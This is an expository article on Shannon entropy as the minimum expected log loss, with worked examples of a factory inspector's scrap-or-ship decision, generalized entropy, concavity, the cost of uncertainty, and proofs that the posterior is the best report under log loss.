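# Shannon entropy as the least expected loss of a decision: log loss, proper scoring rules and the posterior as Bayes action

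## Beliefs, actions, losses and Shannon's measure of uncertainty

Shannon entropy is the standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution. It is also the least loss a person can expect when they must state a probability distribution for something unknown and their loss is minus the logarithm of the probability they stated for the outcome that turns out to be true. They minimize their expected loss by stating their own belief, which is the posterior distribution once data have come in.

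Entropy comes from communication engineering, where Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how much channel capacity the messages from a given source require. Losses come from statistical decision theory, which studies how to choose when the consequences depend on something unknown. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, state the identity between entropy and least expected loss for a finite set of outcomes. Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, state it for a posterior, in their case over an unknown function that takes substantial resources to evaluate.

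### The parts of a decision

The *outcome* is the unknown quantity on which the loss depends. It can be a future event, such as rain tomorrow, a fixed but unmeasured parameter, or a property of a function, such as where it peaks. The *action set* contains the actions available to the decision-maker. The *loss function* $L(x,a)$ measures how bad action $a$ is when the outcome is $x$, with negative values representing gains.

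van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, describes this set-up as a game between a decision-maker and nature. Grünwald and Dawid use the same picture and add a condition that is easy to overlook: nature takes no account of the action. A driver who is deciding whether to brake cannot treat "there will be a crash" as the outcome, because braking changes it. "There is ice on the road" will do.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) note in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that losses follow in principle from the decision-maker's preferences, provided that these satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of rational choice. In practice, they add, it can be hard to know what the loss should be. Everything below assumes that the loss function is given.

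A loss function on its own does not pick an action, since the action that is cheapest for one outcome may be ruinous for another. The decision-maker needs some way of weighing the outcomes. Here the weights are a *belief*, meaning a probability distribution $p$ over the outcomes, and they turn each action into a single number, its *expected loss*:

$$L(p,a)=\sum_x p(x)\,L(x,a).$$

A *Bayes action* is an action with the least expected loss under the current belief. A finite action set always has at least one Bayes action and may have several.

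Averaging the possible losses by probability is a choice, and van Rooyen remarks that a person could reduce them to a single value in some other way. The best-known alternative, minimax, uses only the worst case. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that a Bayes action is optimal relative to the beliefs and losses that went into it, which implies nothing about how well those beliefs match the world. Someone with a foolish belief can therefore take a Bayes action and lose heavily.

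### A part that may be faulty

A factory inspector thinks a part is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and can either scrap it or ship it. Scrapping a sound part forfeits a sale worth 6 euros. Shipping a faulty part leads to a refund and a return that costs 4 euros to handle. Scrapping a faulty part or shipping a sound one carries no loss.

At even odds, scrapping the part has an expected loss of $0.5\times 0+0.5\times 6=3$ euros, and shipping it has an expected loss of $0.5\times 4+0.5\times 0=2$ euros. The Bayes action is to ship, because a return costs less than a lost sale.

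Now the inspector runs a test that is right 80% of the time in either state: it reads "faulty" for 80% of faulty parts and "sound" for 80% of sound ones. Bayes' rule gives the belief that the inspector should hold after seeing the reading. If $p(x)$ is the *prior*, the belief before the data, and $p(d\mid x)$ is the probability of data $d$ when the outcome is $x$, the *posterior* is

$$p(x\mid d)=\frac{p(d\mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'}p(d\mid x')\,p(x')}.$$

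The numerator is the probability that $x$ holds and the data come out as they did. The denominator adds up the same product over all outcomes, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one. For a reading of "faulty",

$$p(\text{faulty}\mid\text{“faulty”})=\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.5}=0.8 .$$

By the same calculation, a reading of "sound" lowers the probability of a fault to 0.2.

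The posterior equals the test's accuracy here only because the prior was even. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. New data change these odds by a factor equal to the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true divided by their probability if it is false. For a "faulty" reading that factor is $0.8/0.2=4$, whatever the prior. Even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. In a better factory, where one part in ten is faulty, the same reading raises the odds from $1/9$ to $4/9$, so the probability of a fault becomes about 0.31.

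With the posterior in hand, the inspector repeats the comparison of expected losses, in euros:

| Action | Loss if faulty | Loss if sound | Expected loss before the test | Expected loss after "faulty" | Expected loss after "sound" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap | 0 | 6 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 4.80 |
| Ship | 4 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 |

The Bayes action switches to scrapping after a "faulty" reading. It remains shipping after a "sound" reading, with a smaller expected loss than before. The switch occurs at a fault probability of 0.6. At that probability both actions have an expected loss of 2.40 euros, so both are Bayes actions, and an inspector who tossed a coin between them would also expect to lose 2.40 euros. Grünwald and Dawid prove that, in general, choosing at random among actions never brings the expected loss below that of the best single action.

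The zeros in the table are partly a bookkeeping choice. An accountant might charge 6 euros for every part that fails to earn its price, whether faulty or sound. Scrapping a faulty part would then cost 6 instead of 0, and shipping one would cost 10 instead of 4. Both expected losses rise by 6 times the probability of a fault, so the ranking of the actions stays the same under every belief. But the least expected loss changes, so its use as a measure of uncertainty depends on where the zeros are placed.

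### Actions that are statements

Guessing a number is also an action, and the loss determines which feature of the belief makes the best guess. Gutmann's Edinburgh course notes, *Probabilistic Modelling and Reasoning* (2025), tabulate the usual cases. If the loss is the squared distance between guess and outcome, the Bayes action is the mean of the belief. If the loss is the distance itself, the Bayes action is the median. If the loss is 1 for any wrong guess and 0 for a right one, the Bayes action is the most probable value.

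The last row of Gutmann's table has a different kind of action, a whole probability distribution $q$. We call an action that states a distribution for the outcome a *report*. Its loss in the table is the *log loss*, $-\log q(x)$, where $x$ is the outcome that actually occurs. The loss is zero if the report gave the truth a probability of 1, large if it gave the truth a small probability, and infinite if it gave the truth a probability of zero, which is one reason Grünwald and Dawid allow infinite losses. The table lists the decision-maker's own distribution as the best report, a claim that needs a proof. The expected loss of that report is the Shannon entropy.

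### Shannon entropy

For a distribution $p$ over finitely many outcomes, the *Shannon entropy* is

$$H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x),$$

where an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. The formula is an average. Each outcome has a score, $-\log p(x)$, which is zero for a certainty and grows as the outcome becomes less probable, and the entropy is the expected score under $p$ itself. (For quantities that vary continuously, a density takes the place of the probabilities, with complications of its own.)

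The base of the logarithm sets the unit. Base 2 gives *bits*, a word Shannon credits to the statistician J. W. Tukey, and the natural logarithm gives natural units, now usually called *nats*. One bit is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ nats. Bits suit yes-or-no questions like the inspector's, and nats are more convenient for calculus.

Before the test, each state of the part has probability 0.5 and a score of $-\log_2 0.5=1$, so the entropy is 1 bit. After a "faulty" reading the scores differ. The likely state, a fault, has a score of $-\log_2 0.8\approx 0.322$ and the unlikely one a score of $-\log_2 0.2\approx 2.322$. The entropy is

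$$0.8\times 0.322+0.2\times 2.322\approx 0.722\text{ bits},$$

or about 0.500 nats. One reading from a test that is right four times in five has thus removed only a little over a quarter of a bit, which is less than most people would guess. The rare surprise is expensive, and it still makes up almost two thirds of the total.

Entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when one outcome is certain. With $n$ possible outcomes, it is at most $\log n$, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. Leinster (2020) gives an example between these extremes in *Entropy and Diversity*, where four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes.

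### Why this formula?

Many functions are zero at certainty and largest at equal chances. Textbooks usually offer two arguments for preferring Shannon's.

One of them concerns code length. Suppose someone records a long run of symbols in zeros and ones, using a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader can always tell where each one ends. Giving frequent symbols shorter codewords reduces the average length. For the four probabilities just mentioned, Leinster uses codewords of one, two, three and three digits, so the average length is $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac14\times2+\tfrac18\times3+\tfrac18\times3=1.75$ digits per symbol, which equals the entropy. No code of this kind has a shorter average. For other distributions an exact match may be impossible, but Shannon's source coding theorem guarantees that the best average length is at least the entropy and less than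 one digit above it. Coding symbols in long enough blocks brings the average per symbol arbitrarily close to the entropy.

For example, suppose the inspector has a long run of parts that all tested "faulty", and each, independently, really is faulty with probability 0.8. A clerk who records the true state of one part at a time needs at least one binary digit per part. If the clerk records them in pairs instead, he can write 0 for two faulty parts, 10 and 110 for the two mixed pairs, and 111 for two sound ones. That averages 1.56 digits per pair, or 0.78 per part. The best code for triples averages 0.728 per part, close to the entropy of 0.722.

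The other argument starts from axioms. Shannon asked for a measure that varies continuously with the probabilities and increases with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely. His third and most restrictive requirement was that when a question is split into two stages, the total uncertainty must equal the uncertainty of the first stage plus the average uncertainty left for the second. Suppose that a faulty part is equally likely to be cracked or warped, so that after a "faulty" reading the probabilities of cracked, warped and sound are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The uncertainty about whether the part is faulty is 0.722 bits. The uncertainty about which fault it has is 1 bit, but that question arises only 80% of the time, so the total should be 0.722 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.522 bits. Applying the formula directly to the three probabilities gives the same figure. Shannon showed that only his formula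 meets all three requirements, up to a constant factor that sets the unit.

*Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (Csiszár, 2008) surveys later work in which mathematicians weakened or replaced these requirements. Csiszár finds the version by Aczél, Forte and Ng the most intuitively appealing. It drops the two-stage rule and requires, among other things, that the uncertainties of two independent quantities add up and that the uncertainty of any pair never exceed the sum of the separate ones. Shannon called his own axioms "in no way necessary" for the theory and thought that the real justification for the measure lay in the results it made possible, such as the coding theorem.

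Neither argument usually involves a decision whose loss depends on the outcome, although choosing a code is a kind of decision. The only input is the list of probabilities, and their order doesn't matter. A part that is faulty with probability 0.8 and a part that is faulty with probability 0.2 both have an entropy of 0.722 bits, but the inspector's best available action has an expected loss of 1.20 euros in the first case and 0.80 euros in the second.

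## The entropy of a decision problem

Both figures in euros come from the same rule: take a belief, work out the expected loss of every available action, and keep the smallest. The rule applies to any action set and any loss function. The number it yields is the *generalized entropy* of the belief $p$,

$$H_L(p)=\inf_{a}L(p,a).$$

The subscript names the loss function and distinguishes this quantity from Shannon's $H(p)$. Here, inf stands for *infimum*, the largest number that no action's expected loss falls below. When a Bayes action exists, the infimum is its expected loss.

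For the inspector, let $r$ be the probability of a fault. Shipping has an expected loss of $4r$ euros and scrapping has one of $6(1-r)$, so

$$H_L(r)=\min\{4r,\;6(1-r)\}.$$

This function rises linearly from zero at $r=0$ to 2.40 euros at $r=0.6$, where the Bayes action switches, then falls linearly to zero at $r=1$. An inspector who is sure of the part's state expects to lose nothing, and one who is unsure expects to lose something, which is roughly how a measure of uncertainty should behave. Other decision problems produce functions that behave much less like a measure of uncertainty.

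### From uncertainty functions to generalized entropy

In *Uncertainty, Information and Sequential Experiments* (1962), Morris DeGroot proposed concave functions of a belief as general measures of uncertainty. (A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line segment between any two of its points.) Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, describes this work as a generalization of Lindley's 1956 approach, which used a Shannon measure to rate statistical experiments before anyone ran them. Feldman (1972), in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*, defined an *uncertainty function* for a finite set of states as a nonnegative, continuous, concave function of the belief.

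DeGroot's *Changes in Utility as Information* (1984) starts from a decision, which Feldman's definition does not mention. A decision-maker maximizes expected utility, and the value of a belief is the expected utility of the best decision under it. Since a loss is a negative utility, DeGroot's value function is $-H_L$, which is convex because $H_L$ is concave.

In 2004, Grünwald and Dawid called the least expected loss of a decision problem its generalized entropy, whatever the loss, and allowed infinitely many outcomes. They built on Dawid's 1994 technical report on measures of discrepancy, uncertainty and dependence, which later authors cite in its 1998 version. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* cites that version for the two best-known cases, in which squared error leads to the variance and log loss to Shannon entropy. Both cases already appear in DeGroot's 1984 paper, which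 traces the logarithmic one to Good in 1969.

### Why the function is concave

Take two beliefs $p_0$ and $p_1$ and a mixture of them, $p_\lambda=(1-\lambda)p_0+\lambda p_1$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Now fix an action $a$. Its expected loss under the mixture is

$$L(p_\lambda,a)=\sum_x\big[(1-\lambda)p_0(x)+\lambda p_1(x)\big]L(x,a)=(1-\lambda)L(p_0,a)+\lambda L(p_1,a).$$

So the expected loss of a fixed action is linear in the belief. For each of the inspector's two actions, the graph of expected loss against belief is a straight line.

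By definition, $L(p_0,a)$ is at least $H_L(p_0)$ and $L(p_1,a)$ is at least $H_L(p_1)$. Putting these into the equation gives

$$L(p_\lambda,a)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)H_L(p_0)+\lambda H_L(p_1).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $a$, so it is a floor under the expected loss of every action. The infimum is the highest such floor. Therefore

$$H_L(p_\lambda)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)H_L(p_0)+\lambda H_L(p_1),$$

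which is what concavity means. The proof needs no particular loss function, and it doesn't even need a Bayes action to exist. In a picture, $H_L$ is the lower edge of a bundle of straight lines, and such an edge can only bend downwards.

Grünwald and Dawid prove the linear step by imagining a coin flip that selects one of the two distributions. The same coin flip also gives a reason to want a measure of uncertainty to be concave. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two bins a part comes from, and 50% of the parts in the first bin and 80% of those in the second are faulty. An inspector who sees the coin ships parts from the first bin and scraps parts from the second, with expected losses of 2.00 and 1.20 euros, or 1.60 on average. Without seeing the coin, the inspector has to choose one action for a part that is faulty with probability 0.65, and the best choice is to scrap it, at an expected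 loss of 2.10 euros.

The colleague's expected loss cannot be lower than the inspector's, because the inspector could ignore the coin and do whatever the colleague does. If a proposed measure of uncertainty were not concave, then for some pair of bins the colleague's uncertainty would be lower than the inspector's average uncertainty, even though the only difference between them is that the colleague did not see the coin.

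Concavity allows the two expected losses to be equal. If 20% of the parts in one bin and 40% of those in the other are faulty, both people ship everything and expect to lose 1.20 euros. The colleague still knows less, but the extra information would not change his decision.

Grünwald and Dawid also show that when the losses are bounded, the entropy changes continuously as the belief changes. The inspector switches from shipping to scrapping at $r=0.6$, but the expected loss doesn't jump there.

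### Three losses for the same part

Code a faulty part as 1 and a sound one as 0, and let the action be a guess $a$, which can be any number. The loss is the squared error $(x-a)^2$. If $m$ is the mean of the belief, then $x-a=(x-m)+(m-a)$. Squaring this and averaging makes the cross term vanish, because $x-m$ averages to zero, and what remains is

$$L(p,a)=\operatorname{Var}(x)+(m-a)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on the guess, and it is zero when $a=m$, so the mean is the Bayes action and the variance is the entropy. For the part, the mean is the fault probability $r$ and the variance is $r(1-r)$, which is 0.25 when $r=0.5$ and 0.16 when $r=0.8$. When $r=0.8$, the best guess is also 0.8, even though the part's value can only be 0 or 1.

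Now suppose the guess has to be 0 or 1. The squared error of a wrong guess is then 1 and that of a right guess is 0, which is the *zero-one loss*. More generally, if the action is to name one of the possible outcomes, the expected loss of naming $a$ is $1-p(a)$. A Bayes action names a *mode*, meaning an outcome with the largest probability, and the entropy is

$$H_L(p)=1-\max_x p(x).$$

For the part, the entropy is 0.5 at even odds and 0.2 at a fault probability of 0.8. Both values are larger than the corresponding variances, although the belief and the losses of the two remaining guesses have not changed. Removing actions can raise the entropy but never lower it.

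The scrap-or-ship problem gives a third function. Each of its straight pieces is the expected loss of one action, as in any problem with finitely many actions.

| Problem | Bayes action | Entropy | At $r=0.5$ | At $r=0.8$ | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Guess $r$ | $r(1-r)$ | 0.25 | 0.16 | 64% |
| Zero-one loss | Name the likelier state | $\min\{r,1-r\}$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | 40% |
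| Scrap or ship | Ship up to $r=0.6$, then scrap | $\min\{4r,6(1-r)\}$ | 2.00 euros | 1.20 euros | 60% |

The rows use different units, so comparing numbers down a column means little except in the last column. That column shows the share of the entropy at even odds that remains after a "faulty" reading, which is 72% for Shannon entropy.

These measures can also disagree about which of two beliefs is more uncertain. A fault probability of 0.6 is less uncertain than 0.5 by variance, zero-one loss and Shannon entropy, but the inspector's expected loss is greatest at 0.6. The disagreement can be drastic when there are more outcomes. Suppose one person thinks a number is either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and another thinks it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 100. The variance is higher for the first belief, at 2,500 against 850. Shannon entropy is higher for the second,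 at about 6.66 bits against 1 bit, and so is zero-one loss, at 0.99 against 0.50. So someone who pays for the squared distance would rather hold the second belief, while someone who is paid only for an exact hit would rather hold the first.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes that two decision-makers need not use the same measure of uncertainty. On this view, the loss each one faces determines the appropriate measure.

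Concavity still excludes some formulas that look reasonable. The square of the variance, $r^2(1-r)^2$, ranks beliefs about the part in the same order as the variance, but it is not concave. If a fair coin decides whether the part comes from a bin with no faulty parts or one in which 20% are faulty, someone who sees the coin has an average score of 0.0128. Someone who misses it has a fault probability of 0.1 and a score of 0.0081, so by this formula missing the coin reduces uncertainty. An acceptable measure must therefore be concave as well as rank beliefs correctly. Dawid and Sebastiani (1999), in *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design*, worked out which measures that depend only on variances and covariances come from a decision problem, and what those problems are.

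### Where the name fits badly

Suppose a new waste levy raises the cost of scrapping a faulty part to 7 euros. Scrapping a sound one still costs 6, and shipping costs 4 if the part is faulty and nothing if it is sound. Shipping now costs less in both states, so the inspector ships everything and the generalized entropy is $4r$. It is 2.00 euros at even odds, 3.20 at a fault probability of 0.8 and 4.00 when the inspector is sure the part is faulty.

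This function is largest where there is no uncertainty. It is still concave, because it is linear, and it meets Feldman's definition of an uncertainty function. But it measures only the loss the inspector expects, and learning more about the part could not save him any money.

The way losses are recorded can cause a similar problem. If the accountant records a cost of 6 euros for scrapping any part and 10 for shipping a faulty one, the entropy is $\min\{10r,6\}$. A "faulty" reading then raises the entropy from 5.00 to 6.00 euros, whereas under the original accounting the same reading lowers it from 2.00 to 1.20. The inspector has the same beliefs and takes the same actions in both cases, so whether the test counts as making him more or less uncertain depends on how the accountant records the losses.

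A decision problem may also have no action that attains the infimum. Suppose a laboratory offers a test lasting any positive whole number $n$ of hours, with an expected loss of $1/n$ euros under every belief. A longer test is always better, so there is no Bayes action, and the entropy is zero even though no test has an expected loss of zero. This is mostly harmless, since a test of a hundred hours has an expected loss of only one cent. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, exclude such problems by assuming that every belief has a best action.

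Grünwald and Dawid describe a problematic case. Suppose a gauge reads between 0 and 1, and its user gives probability one half to its being stuck at exactly 0 and spreads the other half evenly over the range. The user must report a density, with log loss. The user may report a density that equals 1 everywhere except at 0, where it equals some huge number $n$. A single point has no length, so the total area is still 1. The expected loss of this report is $-\tfrac12\ln n$ nats, which falls without limit as $n$ grows, so the entropy is minus infinity even though the user has no idea whether the gauge is stuck.

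### Subtracting the loss that knowledge would leave

The levy and the accountant create the same problem: they add losses that would remain even if the inspector knew the state of the part. The obvious repair is to subtract those losses,

$$U_L(p)=H_L(p)-\sum_x p(x)\,\inf_a L(x,a).$$

The sum is what the decision-maker would expect to lose if they were going to learn the outcome before acting. Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, define entropy by this difference. Frankel and Kamenica define the same quantity in terms of payoffs and call it the *cost of uncertainty*. It is also known as the expected value of perfect information. If the losses are in money, it is the most that a decision-maker who cares only about the expected amount should pay to learn the outcome. The inspector should pay up to 2.00 euros for an infallible test at even odds, and up to 1.20 euros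 at a fault probability of 0.8.

The corrected quantity is never negative, because no action can beat the best one for each outcome. It is zero whenever one outcome is certain, because the two terms are then equal. It remains concave, because the subtracted sum is linear in the belief. Frankel and Kamenica show that, for finitely many states, a function of the belief is the cost of uncertainty of some decision problem exactly when it is concave and zero at certainty. They present the theorem as a restatement of a well-known result.

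Under the levy, the best action for a faulty part costs 4 euros and the best for a sound one costs nothing, so the inspector's corrected entropy is $4r-4r=0$ for every belief. In the accountant's books the subtracted sum is $6r$, and

$$\min\{10r,6\}-6r=\min\{4r,6(1-r)\},$$

which is the original tent. Any charge that depends on the outcome and not on the action drops out in this way. The original table needed no correction because it had a zero for each state, and the same is true of squared error and zero-one loss.

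### Entropy as the loss that full knowledge would remove

Gottwald and Braun treat the subtraction as part of what entropy means. For them, entropy is the average difference in loss between two people who face the same problem. One knows only the distribution of the outcome and must choose a single action to cover every possibility. The other knows the outcome and can choose a separate action for each.

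Gottwald and Braun place people with partial knowledge between these two, and describe a state of knowledge by how finely it divides the possible outcomes into groups. Someone who knows only the distribution has all outcomes in one group, while someone who knows everything has each outcome in its own group. A person can choose a different action for each group, so a finer division never increases the least expected loss. Entropy is the total drop in that loss from the coarsest division to the finest.

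If the part is cracked with probability 0.4, warped with probability 0.4 and sound with probability 0.2, the inspector's entropy is 1.20 euros. Learning whether the part is faulty reduces this to zero, because the losses are the same for a crack and a warp. The same information only reduces the Shannon entropy from 1.522 bits to an average of 0.8 bits, because a faulty part could still be either cracked or warped.

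For log loss with a finite set of outcomes, the subtraction changes nothing, because a report that gives probability 1 to a known outcome has zero loss. For a continuous quantity, someone who knows the exact value can report a density as tall and narrow as they like around it, so their loss has no lower limit. The corrected entropy is then infinite even for a belief whose uncorrected entropy is finite. Gottwald and Braun count this as a merit, because it takes infinitely many binary digits to write down such a value exactly. However, the corrected measure cannot rank a narrow belief against a wide one, since it is infinite for both.

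### Is it uncertainty or a cost?

The repair also fails to answer the more basic objection that the least expected loss measures cost rather than uncertainty. Under the levy, an inspector at even odds has a corrected entropy of zero, even though he does not know whether the part is faulty. Doubling every price also doubles the entropy, although the inspector knows just as much as before.

One answer is to claim only that $U_L$ measures the uncertainty that matters to a given decision. For someone deciding whether to buy a test, that is the relevant quantity, and the 0.8 bits about cracks and warps are irrelevant. But $U_L$ is a poor substitute for a general measure of uncertainty if the person does not yet know what they will use their belief for.

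DeGroot replies that adopting a particular function of the belief to measure uncertainty is "tantamount to the choice of a utility function". He therefore thinks the distinction some authors had drawn between measures of information that use a utility function and those that use only the probabilities is less sharp than it looks. On this argument, someone who measures uncertainty by the variance has already decided how bad it is to be wrong by two units compared with one.

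This argument works well against the idea that a formula in the probabilities alone must be neutral, but it is a weaker defence of the name "entropy". Frankel and Kamenica point out that more than one decision problem can lie behind the same measure. Shannon entropy arises both from reporting a distribution under log loss and from choosing a code with short codewords. So we can't tell from the formula which decision its user has in mind, or whether they have one in mind at all. They may choose Shannon's measure because they want the two-stage rule to hold, without caring about any loss function that yields it.

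## Why the posterior is the best report under log loss

Someone who has no use for a belief may still have to decide how to state it. In *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, Bernardo (1979) had scientists in mind, who in his view cannot normally be expected to know the utility of their results. The inspector can face the same decision if his firm asks him for the probability that a part is faulty, then takes the part apart and scores his answer by log loss. Reporting his posterior minimizes his expected loss, which is then the posterior's Shannon entropy.

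This claim has five premises, in which $p$ stands for the posterior and $q$ for a report:

1. The action set is a set of probability distributions over the outcomes.
2. The posterior $p$ belongs to that set.
3. A report $q$ has a loss of $-\log q(x)$ when the outcome is $x$.
4. The decision-maker averages losses under $p$.
5. The Shannon entropy $H(p)$ is finite.

It follows that $p$ is a Bayes action, that no other report is one, and that

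$$\inf_q L(p,q)=L(p,p)=H(p).$$

The two proofs below assume a finite number $n$ of outcomes. The entropy is then at most $\log n$, so the fifth premise holds automatically. Similar proofs work for densities under some extra conditions.

### Splitting the expected loss

For any report $q$, adding and subtracting $\log p(x)$ gives

$$L(p,q)=-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{H(p)}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

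The last term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Outcomes with $p(x)=0$ contribute nothing to it. It is infinite if the report gives probability zero to an outcome with positive probability under $p$.

The entropy does not depend on the report, so a decision-maker can only change the divergence. Reporting $p$ makes every ratio 1 and the divergence zero. We still have to prove that no report makes the divergence negative, which isn't obvious because single terms can be negative. If the posterior probability of a fault is 0.8 and the inspector reports 0.9, the term for a faulty part is $0.8\log_2(0.8/0.9)\approx-0.136$ bits.

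The proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a concave function, the average of the function's values is at most its value at the average. With two points this is just the definition of concavity, and the case of more points follows by adding them one at a time. The logarithm is concave, so

$$-D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{p(x)>0}p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\ \le\ \log\sum_{p(x)>0}p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\log\sum_{p(x)>0}q(x)\ \le\ \log 1=0.$$

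Hence $D(p\,\|\,q)\ge 0$, a result that Grünwald and Dawid call the information inequality.

For the report of 0.9, the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is 1.125 for a faulty part and 0.5 for a sound one. Its average is $0.8\times1.125+0.2\times0.5=1$, but the average of its logarithm is $-0.064$ bits. Raising the reported probability of a fault from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces the loss by only 0.170 bits when the part is faulty, but increases it by one bit when the part is sound, because it halves the probability given to a sound part.

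The same chain of inequalities shows that $p$ is the only best report. The graph of the logarithm has no straight piece, so Jensen's inequality is an equality only if $q(x)/p(x)$ is the same for every outcome with $p(x)>0$. The final inequality is an equality only if $q$ gives every other outcome probability zero. A report that meets both conditions is a constant multiple of $p$, and since both sum to one, the constant is 1. Two reports therefore can't tie for best, as scrapping and shipping do at a fault probability of 0.6.

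### Adjusting the report

A second proof treats the probabilities in the report as quantities to adjust. It is easiest in natural logarithms, because a change of base only multiplies every loss by a constant. Suppose first that $p(x)>0$ for every outcome. The task is to minimize $-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)$ while keeping the sum of the $q(x)$ equal to one. Lagrange's method multiplies the constraint by an unknown number $\lambda$ and adds it to the expected loss:

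$$F(q,\lambda)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)+\lambda\Big(\sum_x q(x)-1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(x)$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q(x)=\frac{p(x)}{\lambda}.$$

Since $p$ and $q$ both sum to one, $\lambda=1$ and $q=p$.

The derivative also shows why the inspector should not exaggerate. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of probability to outcome $x$ lowers the expected loss by about $\varepsilon\,p(x)/q(x)$. At a report of 0.9, the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is $0.8/0.9\approx0.89$ for a faulty part and $0.2/0.1=2$ for a sound one, so he gains by moving probability from "faulty" to "sound". There is no further gain once the ratios are equal, at a report of 0.8.

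A zero derivative can also occur at a maximum, so the proof must also show that this point is a minimum. The graph of $-\ln$ curves upwards everywhere, which makes the expected loss a strictly convex function of the report. On a set defined by a linear constraint, such a function has at most one minimum, and any point that satisfies Lagrange's condition is that minimum. If some outcomes have $p(x)=0$, moving probability from them to outcomes with $p(x)>0$ lowers the expected loss, so the best report gives them none.

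### What a wrong report costs

After a "faulty" reading the inspector's posterior probability of a fault is 0.8. The table gives his losses in bits for several reports.

| Reported probability of a fault | Loss if faulty | Loss if sound | Expected loss | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.278 |
| 0.7 | 0.515 | 1.737 | 0.759 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 0.322 | 2.322 | 0.722 | 0 |
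| 0.9 | 0.152 | 3.322 | 0.786 | 0.064 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 6.644 | 1.340 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

A small error, such as reporting 0.81, adds less than 0.0005 bits to the expected loss, but a large one can add far more, especially if the report is overconfident. Reporting 0.99 has a higher expected loss than reporting even odds, which the inspector could have done without running the test.

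In coding, the excess is the average number of binary digits a code uses beyond the entropy. Grünwald and Dawid point out that any code in which no codeword is the start of another corresponds to a report, with $q(x)=2^{-\text{length}}$. The clerk who recorded parts in pairs used codewords of one, two, three and three digits, which correspond to reporting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 for the four kinds of pair. The true probabilities are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, with an entropy of 1.444 bits. His code averages 1.56 digits per pair, which exceeds the entropy by 0.116, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

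### Where the premises matter

The reported probabilities have to sum to one, because otherwise the inspector could write 1 beside both "faulty" and "sound" and his loss would be zero whatever he found. He also has to be able to report the posterior. If the form offered only 50% and 90%, his best choice would be 90%, and his expected loss would be above the entropy.

The premise of finite entropy can fail only when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, then draws a ticket at random from box $k$, where $k$ is the number of tosses. Box $k$ holds $2^{2^k}$ tickets (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on). Drawing from box $k$ has an entropy of $2^k$ bits and happens with probability $2^{-k}$, so by Shannon's two-stage rule each box adds one bit to the total entropy, which is therefore infinite. Every report about the ticket then has infinite expected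 loss, even the true distribution, so we cannot tell a good report from a bad one by comparing expected losses.

Grünwald and Dawid's definition of a Bayes action gets around this. It subtracts the losses of two actions outcome by outcome and only then takes the average. An action is a Bayes action if the average difference, rival's loss minus its own, is never negative. When the action is to report $p$ and the rival is $q$, that average is

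$$\sum_x p(x)\big[-\log q(x)+\log p(x)\big]=D(p\,\|\,q).$$

So $p$ is still the only best report, even though its expected loss is infinite.

### Reporting one property of an unknown function

Neiswanger and colleagues need a version in which the loss depends on only part of what is unknown. Suppose an engineer does not know the function $f$ that gives a glue's strength at each curing temperature, but the firm only asks for $\theta_f$, the temperature at which the glue is strongest. The engineer reports a distribution $q$ over temperatures, and the loss is $-\log q(\theta_f)$.

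The best report is the *marginal posterior* of the property. It gives each temperature $t$ the total posterior probability of all the functions that peak there:

$$p(t\mid d)=\sum_{f:\,\theta_f=t}p(f\mid d).$$

The proof groups the functions by where they peak. Functions with the same peak lead to the same loss, so

$$\sum_f p(f\mid d)\,[-\log q(\theta_f)]=\sum_t p(t\mid d)\,[-\log q(t)].$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected log loss with $t$ as the outcome, so either of the earlier proofs completes the argument. The least expected loss is the Shannon entropy of the property, with an integral in place of the sum when the property is continuous. Neiswanger and colleagues' proof takes the reports to be distributions over the function's inputs. That is correct for the location of a peak, but for another property, such as the peak's height, the reports should be distributions over its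 values.

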